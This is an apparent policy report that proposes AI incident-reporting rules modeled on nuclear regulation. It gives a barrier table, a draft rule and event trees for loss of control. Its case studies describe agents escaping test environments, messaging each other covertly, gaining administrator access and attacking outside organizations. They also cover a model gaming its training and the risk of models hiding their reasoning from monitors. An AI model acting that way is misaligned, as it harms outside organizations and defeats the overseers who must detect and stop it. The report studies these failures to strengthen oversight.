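The companies' strongest defense may be that the Act did not apply. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

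A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. Stanciuc describes another possible argument, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research.

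The dispute was foreseeable, because lawyers were already unsure in April 2025 how the Act applied during development, according to *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future incidents may not be.

The official's interpretation seems reasonable for an escape that hurts outsiders, since the reason for exempting research is weaker once its effects leave the laboratory. But it would not give the AI Office an early warning. If the Act applies only after an escaped model affects the market, a company that finds a hole in its test environment does not have to report it.

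### Near misses in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) can easily give too favorable an impression of near-miss reporting elsewhere. It assesses 24 countries using public information up to August 31 and finds that six had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, one of the lowest totals among its 22 indicators.

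Those six countries do not necessarily require anyone to report near misses. To qualify, a country needed an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report incidents and a public record of handling at least one incident. The researchers also checked whether the duty covered near misses, but a country could get the highest grade even if it didn't. They published grades for the whole indicator but not the answers to each question, so the number of countries with a near-miss rule could be higher or lower than six.

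Sidhu and colleagues looked for working systems rather than legal duties to report, and found no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI comparable to that in mature high-risk industries.

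## Writing a reportable condition for AI: which barriers count and when they are degraded

To require reports of weakened AI safeguards, a legislature would have to list the safeguards and set a standard for each. The NRC could refer to three physical barriers and a set of approved documents. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, but *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a test that would provide part of one.

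### Ortega's test

Ortega, a researcher at Apollo Research, wants developers to write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack or loss of control. Its broad claims rest on narrower ones, which rest on evidence such as test results. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

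Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure. The developer then finds that somebody is using the model's guidance to attack an electrical substation. The claim is false, so the developer has to report the event, even if the attack fails.

Ortega cites the NRC as a precedent for using clear criteria and for including events that came nowhere near causing harm. In 2024, for instance, a nuclear company in Connecticut notified the agency that a plant's secondary containment had been nonfunctional for eight hours, although there was no sign that the core would melt.

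The main alternative is the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega objects that staff on call may be unable to judge what is plausible. If a model is about to help flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic, they may have no water or cybersecurity expert to ask. They can more easily compare the event with a claim written down beforehand, much as a nuclear engineer compares a flawed weld with the ASME code.

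Ortega's proposal has some important gaps. It sets no standard for how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, and almost any odd behavior weakens some claim slightly. Developers would also have an incentive to make few claims, though Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist on some broad claims. The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, all of which happened during tests. A switched-off monitor would count only if the developer had made a claim about monitoring.

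### Six barriers

A legislature could close the last of these gaps by naming the barriers that every developer must describe. The table below and the draft rule further on are illustrations written for this reference, and no agency has adopted either. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and its behavior in tests.

| Barrier | Evidence that it is seriously degraded | Written baseline |
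|---|---|---|
| Trained dispositions, such as staying within instructions | The model does forbidden things far more often, or far worse ones, than the developer reported | System card |
| Containment of test environments | A model in a closed test can reach the internet, another test or a company system | Test plan, rules for outside testers |
| Limits on permissions | An agent has, or can get, important access that its task does not call for | Access policy, safety framework |
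| Monitoring of actions and reasoning | A monitor is off, covers less than the developer stated or misses too many planted cases | Safety case, risk report |
| Security of model weights | An unauthorized person or an AI agent could have copied the weights | Security section of the safety framework |
| Ability to stop a system and roll it back | A drill fails or takes too long, or there is no sound earlier version to return to | Incident response plan |

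Trained dispositions are the hardest of the six to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in which its models had attacked real organizations. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even if this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but its audits before release had not revealed that they could be so severe.

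A system card could give the rate of such behavior in a standard test, and the developer could then report any later rate far above it, much as a nuclear plant compares its failed fuel rods with the number it expected. But the comparison would depend on the quality of the test, and Anthropic admits that reliably finding the most worrying behavior before release is still difficult.

Containment is much easier to specify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, a test runs in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape, under close supervision, and checks that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete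 a task often start looking for a solution elsewhere. These practices already resemble a nuclear plant's technical specifications because they specify a required condition and when to test for it.

Permissions limit what an agent can do if it escapes or misbehaves. Agents often have more access than they need, so reporting every unnecessary password would be impractical. The baseline has to state what each kind of agent may reach. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, and an inspector could check whether they still do.

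Developers rely heavily on monitoring, including automated reading of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the company's ability to monitor its models "a core pillar" of its safety cases, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization.

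This barrier can therefore wear out gradually, like a steam generator tube, without any event that would prompt a report under Ortega's test. To notice the wear, a developer has to keep measuring how well the monitor works, for instance by regularly testing it on planted examples of misbehavior. The developer also has to decide beforehand what share of them the monitor may miss. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because those systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

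For the weights, the table uses "could have copied" because a developer may never find out whether somebody did. The NRC chose similar wording for safety functions. The ability to stop a system is easy to test with a drill if the developer has set a time limit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a limit that the company introduced after its agents escaped. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

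Rolling back requires a sound earlier version of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it earned rewards for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a version that had not learned these habits. The model's disposition had started to degrade as a barrier, but rollback, another barrier, still worked.

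One fault can weaken several of the six barriers at once, so a count of the barriers still standing can be misleading.

### Baselines that developers write themselves

One objection is that AI has no counterpart to a nuclear plant's technical specifications or the ASME code, so developers could define "seriously degraded" however they want.

One reply is to hold developers to the safeguards they say they have. Their documents are becoming specific enough for this. For example, Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, has a separate section on the company's security and monitoring safeguards. If a developer's argument that a model is safe depends on a monitor, the argument is weaker, by the developer's own reasoning, while the monitor is off. People can accept this without agreeing on how dangerous the model is in general.

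But a developer can also write a bad baseline, so that a barrier matches its description and is still too weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The NRC's rule also misses most hazards in an approved design, but the limitation is more serious for AI because in most cases no regulator has approved the baseline.

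Developers may also respond by promising less. Ortega's remedy is for an agency to review every case before release, which would take a lot of expert staff. An alternative that needs fewer staff is to treat a barrier as missing unless the developer has stated what it covers, how they test it and what result counts as failure. A sentence like "we monitor our systems as appropriate" would not be enough. To stop developers from lowering a standard after they miss it, the rule could apply the version in force when the problem began.

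This would not remove the incentive entirely. A developer that promises to monitor every internal agent would still file more reports than one that promises to monitor a tenth of them. For at least the first few years, each company's number of reports would depend on how much it had promised as well as on how safe it was.

### A draft rule

The following draft combines Ortega's written baseline with the NRC's focus on barriers. It would apply to the same large developers as the state laws.

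> A developer must notify the agency within 24 hours after anyone on its staff, or testing on its behalf, has good reason to believe that a safety barrier around one of its frontier AI systems is seriously degraded, or was at any time in the past three years. It must file a written report within 60 days. Both duties apply even if the system did not misbehave and nobody came to harm, and they cover training, testing, internal use and public release. The safety barriers are trained dispositions, containment of test environments, limits on permissions, monitoring of actions and reasoning, security of model weights, and the ability to stop the system and roll it back. A barrier is seriously degraded if it is missing, or if it falls so far short of the developer's written description that the developer cannot rely on it. It counts as missing if no description in force at the time stated what it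 covered, how the developer tested it and what result would count as failure. A barrier that the developer turns off on purpose is not degraded if a written plan names the barriers that replace it and those barriers work. Misbehavior that a developer or tester deliberately elicited is not reportable in itself, but a weakness that the test reveals is reportable if it also affects a system outside the test. The developer may log a shortfall instead of reporting it if it affected only one barrier for less than an hour and the developer can show that no AI system exploited it.

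The 24-hour deadline comes from Ortega. It is longer than the eight hours a nuclear plant has to report a degraded barrier, but much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The written report needs more time because the causes of misbehavior are hard to find. OpenAI's full technical report came 38 days after the alert that exposed its escaped agents, so a 30-day limit would have forced the company to file an unfinished one.

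The limit is as short as one hour because AI developers run enormous numbers of agents, some of which probe their surroundings. A nuclear plant can often run for days with a safety system out of service, since it seldom needs its emergency pumps. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The exact limit is still a guess, and an agency would have to adjust it based on how many reports arrived.

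The draft applies to barriers as a whole because individual faults are too common. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models by reward. During the roughly month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. If each were reportable, the agency would receive the flood of minor reports that nuclear companies warned about in 1999. But Anthropic believes such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior, so an agency that never hears about them will miss some early warnings. Reporting an annual total of flagged environments might be a reasonable compromise.

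"Cannot rely on it" takes judgment, so an agency could publish decided examples, as the NRC does for "seriously degraded".

### What the report must contain

The first notice can be short. Ortega suggests a form with space for the events leading up to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done about it.

The written report has to help other people find the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort possible causes into three groups. System factors are choices made in development, such as training data, learning methods and the standing instructions a model receives. Contextual factors include the task, the tools an agent can use and the information it finds. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, an agent might send private data to a stranger because a web page contained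 hidden instructions. The page is a contextual factor and poor filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor, and different people can fix each one.

Investigators need logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools to test these explanations. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include this material because it is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a developer should put in the report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request.

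According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigations to cover the safeguards that were active, any steps the agent took to deceive people, and whether separate copies of a model colluded. METR also wants them to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the planned fix would address the cause. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

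All of this assumes that an agent did something. If a barrier was degraded and nothing happened, there is no behavior to explain, and the agency mainly needs to know how exposed the developer was. A report under the draft rule should therefore include:

- the barrier, the description it fell short of and by how much
- when the problem began, how somebody found it, and which models and roughly how many runs it affected
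- which other barriers were working at the time and which ones the developer had turned off
- what the models did, including their actions, written reasoning, tools and permissions
- the cause, as far as the developer knows it, and earlier problems of the same kind
- what the developer has changed and how it tested the change

The item about other barriers corresponds to the list of backup equipment in an LER, and any score for the event would depend on it.

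Developers also have to preserve the evidence. In early July 2026, before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, it rebuilt an internal service they had been using to leave each other messages, which erased the messages. The three-year period in the draft would be meaningful only if developers kept test logs for about that long, which could be expensive.

Reports also need corrections. On July 30 Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also missed a fourth incident, from January, in its first search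 and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic was right to publish quickly, but a regulator that filed the July account and never updated it would have recorded the wrong cause.

### OpenAI's escaped agents

Most of the six barriers failed in the OpenAI incident. Agents escaped isolated environments, communicated with each other even though OpenAI meant them to work separately, and obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The models had learned to cheat and to persist with tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but those monitors were not running on these evaluations. The company quarantined the weights of the main model involved, and its account does not mention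 anybody copying them.

The draft would have required a notice within a day of the early warnings in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because it counts what any staff member has good reason to believe. An internal team had seen the agents' messages by then, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about them or understand their importance. Under a rule like the NRC's 2024 guidance, where discovery can wait until an evaluation is complete, OpenAI might not have had to give notice until its investigation in late July.

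A notice in May might not have prevented the attack, since the agency might have filed it without acting and OpenAI might have fixed only the one service. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to collect the facts and sign the notice, which might have gotten the information to the people who needed it in July.

The missing monitor is a harder case because OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and a written plan could have named that environment as the replacement for monitoring. The missing monitor would then have become reportable only when the isolation failed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since the company made it after studying the incident.

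OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, two days after the alert. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AI companies may not always report the incidents they identify. It quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

### Anthropic's open connection

In Anthropic's case, the containment was missing from the start. The company had deliberately turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it later admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. Under the draft, removing the safeguards would have been acceptable if the containment had worked. Because it did not, Anthropic would have had to report both the missing containment and the removed safeguards.

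The 24 hours would have started on July 23, when Anthropic's reviewers found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30, so the draft would have sped up notification by less than a week. It would have helped much more if the testers had been checking the connection before each run, as Anthropic now asks them to. Anthropic's change of mind about the cause would not have affected the duty to report, because the connection was open whether the models were misaligned or confused.

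The draft is less clear about some of Anthropic's other findings. The company reviewed its recent internal tests and found several misconfigured environments that models had taken advantage of, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. Because models had taken advantage of them, the developer could not simply log these cases. Whether they were reportable would depend on how far each environment fell short of its description, and Anthropic has not published that information.

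In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online during an AISI evaluation. According to Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The containment was therefore not degraded in the ordinary sense. The draft would still require a report if no written plan named a replacement for the containment, or if the replacement failed. The model's conduct could also be reportable separately as a degraded disposition. The draft also covers people who test on a developer's behalf, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that includes a foreign government's laboratory.

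### A failure that testers set out to elicit

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

None of these runs would be reportable on its own. But the 80 percent rate is evidence of a weakness in a model that some of Anthropic's partners use without cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic considers the behavior more serious than anything in its earlier system cards. The draft would probably require a report on the model's dispositions, although the real incident would already have prompted one. The 30 percent rate is more ambiguous because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was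 simulated. Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to the real world.

In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. The model tried to break out of simulated test environments and attacked simulated companies. None of this behavior would be reportable, because the researchers wanted a badly behaved model and did not rely on its dispositions for safety. They would still have to report a failure of the model's real containment.

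The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would exempt far more. It would require reports of certain events only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This limit would probably exclude the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents, even though real organizations were among the targets.

The draft may also lead companies to invite fewer testers, because they would have to report every serious weakness the testers found. In one such test, which METR announced in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Under the draft, finding such weaknesses would at least not be an offense.

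### A monitor that was off

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor all of its internal coding agents. A software update turns the monitor off, and nobody notices for nine days. The developer then runs the saved logs through the monitor and finds no misbehavior. Under the draft, the developer must still report the gap because the barrier was missing for more than an hour, and the report should include the clean logs.

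If the outage had lasted 40 minutes, the developer could have logged it instead of reporting it, provided the records were complete. If the same update had also stopped the logging, the developer could not have shown that no agent took advantage of the outage, so it would have had to report even a short one.

In a less visible case, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the models' chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations and added safeguards, and its account does not connect the accident to any particular misbehavior. But a model that has learned to hide its reasoning may keep doing so, unlike a monitor, which works again once it is turned back on. Whether the accident was serious enough to report would depend on how many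 runs it affected and how much less the models' reasoning revealed afterward. The draft could settle this only if Anthropic had already written down limits for both.

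## Building an accident model for AI loss of control

A report can establish that a monitor was off for nine days, but not how much closer the outage brought the developer to losing control of its agents, because that depends on what else would have had to go wrong. For reactors, the NRC uses a model of the plant to estimate how much closer an event brought it to core damage. A model for AI would need the same four parts: an end state in place of core damage, a list of initiating events, the safeguards in the order they would act, and the probability that each safeguard fails.

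So far, researchers have mostly built such models for other AI risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and held a workshop with 22 experts. They found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, but loss of control has no equivalent.

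### Choosing an end state

Core damage works well as an end state because engineers can recognize it and the worst reactor accidents pass through it. It also comes early enough that people may still have time to protect the public.

Neither of the main definitions of loss of control suits this purpose. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice is too broad. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets it. So might a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition is too strict. It excludes both cases because people could easily regain control.

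Stix and colleagues also searched 130 works for scenarios and found 40 about loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction. On their scale, a minor deviation becomes a "bounded" loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage.

| Candidate end state | Can people observe it? | How final is it? |
|---|---|---|
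| People cannot reliably direct a model | Yes, and it arguably happens already | Not at all; they usually regain control easily |
| The developer cannot stop a system within a set time | Yes, by trying to stop it | Partly; outsiders may still be able to shut it down |
| Damage above $1.4 billion | Yes, but only afterward | Partly; containing it may be very costly |
| No clear path to regaining control | Perhaps only in hindsight | Close to permanent |
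| Human extinction | No | Permanent |

The closest match to core damage is a developer being unable to stop its AI system within a set time. This is serious in itself, and logs could record when staff tried to stop the system and when it stopped. If the accident model instead ended at a set level of damage, the score would also depend on how well power companies or hospitals coped. If it extended to the point of no return, it would need probabilities for how governments and other AI companies would respond, which nobody can estimate well.

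An agency could define the end state as an AI system that acts against its developer's instructions and that the developer cannot stop within 24 hours of trying. The 24 hours are arbitrary, and no agency has adopted this definition. It also leaves out some forms of loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes a company's inability to reverse changes that AI has made to the company's code, a problem that could continue after the agent has stopped. People might also gradually come to depend on a system until they stop overseeing it, even though they could still turn it off. These cases would need separate end states.

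### An event tree for an escaped agent

Several kinds of event could start a loss of control. An agent might get outside its permitted environment or misuse access it legitimately has. Somebody might copy a model's weights. A model might also influence its own training or the tests meant to check it. No list will be complete, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk.

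Suppose an agent in a closed test finds an open connection and reaches the internet. Containment has failed, and the remaining safeguards form the branches of the tree:

1. Does the agent stop by itself? If its training holds, it stops or reports the opening, and the sequence ends there.
2. Do its permissions limit what it can reach? If it can get no passwords, money or computing power, it can do little outside, and the sequence ends when the test does.
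3. Does a monitor raise the alarm in time? If not, the staff have no reason to act, and the next question is whether the weights are secure.
4. Do the staff stop the agent in time? If they do, the sequence ends. If they hesitate or cannot find all of its processes, it continues.
5. Do the model's weights stay where they are? If they do, the agent still depends on the developer's computers, and the developer can end the sequence by shutting them down.
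6. If a copy is running elsewhere, can its host or the authorities shut it down within 24 hours? If not, the sequence has reached the end state.

Two paths lead to the end state, one in which the monitor raises no alarm and one in which the response is too slow. On both paths, the agent's training, its permissions, the security of the weights and the outside response all have to fail. The tree is simplified and has no branch, for example, for an agent that continues on another company's model.

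The agents that attacked Hugging Face got far along the first path, although the safeguard protecting the weights seems to have held. An analyst following the NRC's approach would still assign that safeguard some probability of failure.

### Where the probabilities could come from

Evaluations can help estimate how likely an agent is to use an opening, as with the 80 percent rate for Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. But Jackson and colleagues caution that evaluations are better at showing that a capability exists than at estimating how often it would cause trouble in practice.

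Developers can test monitors and staff response with red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team could plant 200 examples of misbehavior and count how many the monitor misses, and a drill could measure how long staff take to stop an agent. An exercise that finds nothing is weaker evidence because, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out, testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out everything a system can do.

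Logs can show how often agents get out in the first place. The incidents in Anthropic's first review, for example, work out to about one in 23,500 test runs. This rate would be a poor guide to another company's coding agents. It also combines the chance that a connection is open with the chance that a model misuses it, which the tree keeps separate.

Experts would have to estimate the rest, such as whether a cloud company could find and shut down a stolen copy within a day. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that few people know enough about both AI and the field in question. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate the experts. This is cheaper, but it relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the resulting bias could grow as models become more capable.

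### Safeguards that fail together

Common-cause failures can distort an AI score as badly as they can distort a reactor score. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they share every weakness.

AI safeguards are especially likely to share weaknesses when one language model monitors another. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, better monitors may miss fewer attacks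 but will be more likely to miss the same ones as each other.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the effect in ten models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The ten judges therefore provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5). The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

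Suppose that two monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 attack in 100. With a correlation of 0.21, the figure is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 in 100. If they have exactly the same blind spots, it is 10 in 100.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so the correlation for missed sabotage could be quite different. It might be highest when the monitor and the agent are the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software that AI models write, defend and test. A flaw that falls in the models' shared blind spots can get past all three stages.

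Training methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behavior. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are all easy to add to current models, but they share almost all of their weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

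Analysts can still build an event tree, since reactor models also have to allow for common-cause failures. Developers can run the same planted attacks past all their monitors and count how often the monitors miss the same attack. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for judges, using a small set of trusted examples. Where data are lacking, an analyst can calculate the score twice, first assuming the safeguards are independent and then assuming they are fully dependent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* included an appendix on techniques for bounding common-cause failures.

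Developers can also use different kinds of safeguards. A firewall that blocks all outbound traffic does not share a language model monitor's blind spots, although one careless administrator could disable both. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others.

### Tests that a model may recognize

A diesel generator works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a capable AI model may detect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Tests can therefore understate how often a model misbehaves. They can also overstate it if a model acts harmfully because it has detected that the scenario isn't real, as the newer models in Anthropic's exercise may have done.

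An analyst can avoid this problem by assuming that the agent misbehaves whenever it has the opportunity, which means setting its training's failure probability to 1. The score then depends on safeguards that are easier to test, such as the firewall and the stop procedure. But a developer gets no credit for a better-behaved model. With logs of real work, an analyst could justify a lower probability.

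This doesn't solve the problem for the other branches. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system can find ways of failing that its designers didn't anticipate, so a firewall that stopped every human tester might not stop the model.

### New models and missing failure rates

A new AI model can change several branches of the tree at once. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that upgrades its coding agent overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. Jackson and colleagues say that most AI risk models describe risk at a single point in time. Analysts could build change into these models, but that would add many more uncertain numbers. They could instead update the models often, though workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

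Much of the tree could still apply after a model upgrade. The company's permissions, security for the weights and stop drills may not have changed, so the old estimates are a reasonable start, though they need new tests if the model is more capable. The new agent's behavior and the monitor's miss rate need new estimates with wide ranges, which can narrow as logs accumulate.

Reactor analysts have far more data from comparable equipment than AI analysts do. For one update of its plant models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used records from 1998 to 2002 to estimate failure rates for some 150 combinations of component and type of failure, covering about 50 types of component. AI data from five years ago would come from models that have little in common with current ones.

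AI developers do have one advantage, because a single model runs in an enormous number of sessions. But those sessions all share that model's flaws, so developers can learn little from them about the next model or another company's.

### How nuclear analysts managed without data

Early estimates of reactor risk were poor. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes several attempts by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. In 1957 the commission polled experts and put the chance of a major accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. In the 1960s a contractor with little operating data could say only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶. The commission's regulatory staff concluded that these 1960s estimates were useless.

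Experts later disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical advisor to the commission, complained of "fake probabilities". One consultant's estimate of one in 1,000 allowed for failures with a shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of several similar monitors could easily be as overoptimistic as General Electric was.

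The *Reactor Safety Study* could use data with large uncertainties because it needed results accurate only to about a factor of ten, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The analysts gave each failure rate a range instead of a single value and carried the ranges through the calculation. They compared their figures with nuclear and industrial experience and used engineering judgment to decide which data applied.

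The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* presented very low accident probabilities with more assurance than the data justified, as the agency acknowledges in its own history of the study. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. Wellock writes that the study regained its credibility because it had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

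Like the nuclear models, an accident model for AI loss of control could show which safeguards matter most before anyone trusts its overall risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same measure would reduce it most. However, nuclear analysts could use data on pumps and valves from other industries, while no comparable outside data exist for several branches of the AI tree.

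### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates and calculate the system's failure rate from them, so assessors instead work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the ways it can affect the world, and the areas of life it could harm. They trace paths to harm forward from the system and backward from the damage. They then place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.

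The result is a report card for the whole system, which developers and regulators can produce with a workbook. A precursor program could borrow the bands and the record of assumptions, but it would still need an event tree to work out how much one missing monitor changed the risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is closer to nuclear practice. It uses event trees and fault trees to describe how harm could happen and gives each step a probability. Jackson and colleagues explain that analysts first estimate the risk without AI from historical data. Experts then use benchmark results to judge how much AI changes each step, and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to the final estimate. A companion study of cyberattacks found that AI increased the risk across attack types: some attacks gained new capabilities, while others became faster or required less skill.

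This is harder for loss of control, because there is no historical rate to start from. The model's parameters may also depend on each other. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it, can instead represent dependence directly. However, the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly, and the standard version cannot include feedback loops.

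Nobody can yet check such models against actual catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues add that the near misses that might substitute for them are poorly documented. A reporting rule would help fill that gap, so it makes sense to start collecting reports before the accident model is good enough to score them.

### The case against chains of events

Some safety engineers prefer a different kind of accident model for AI. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system becomes unsafe when its controllers fail to keep it within certain limits. The associated method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could cause them. Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Third, they look for control actions that could be unsafe. Fourth,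 they work out why those actions might occur.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies the STPA hazard analysis method to AI. An action such as shutting down an agent can be unsafe in four ways: nobody does it when it is necessary, somebody does it when it is unnecessary, it happens at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Timing is a particular concern because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals.

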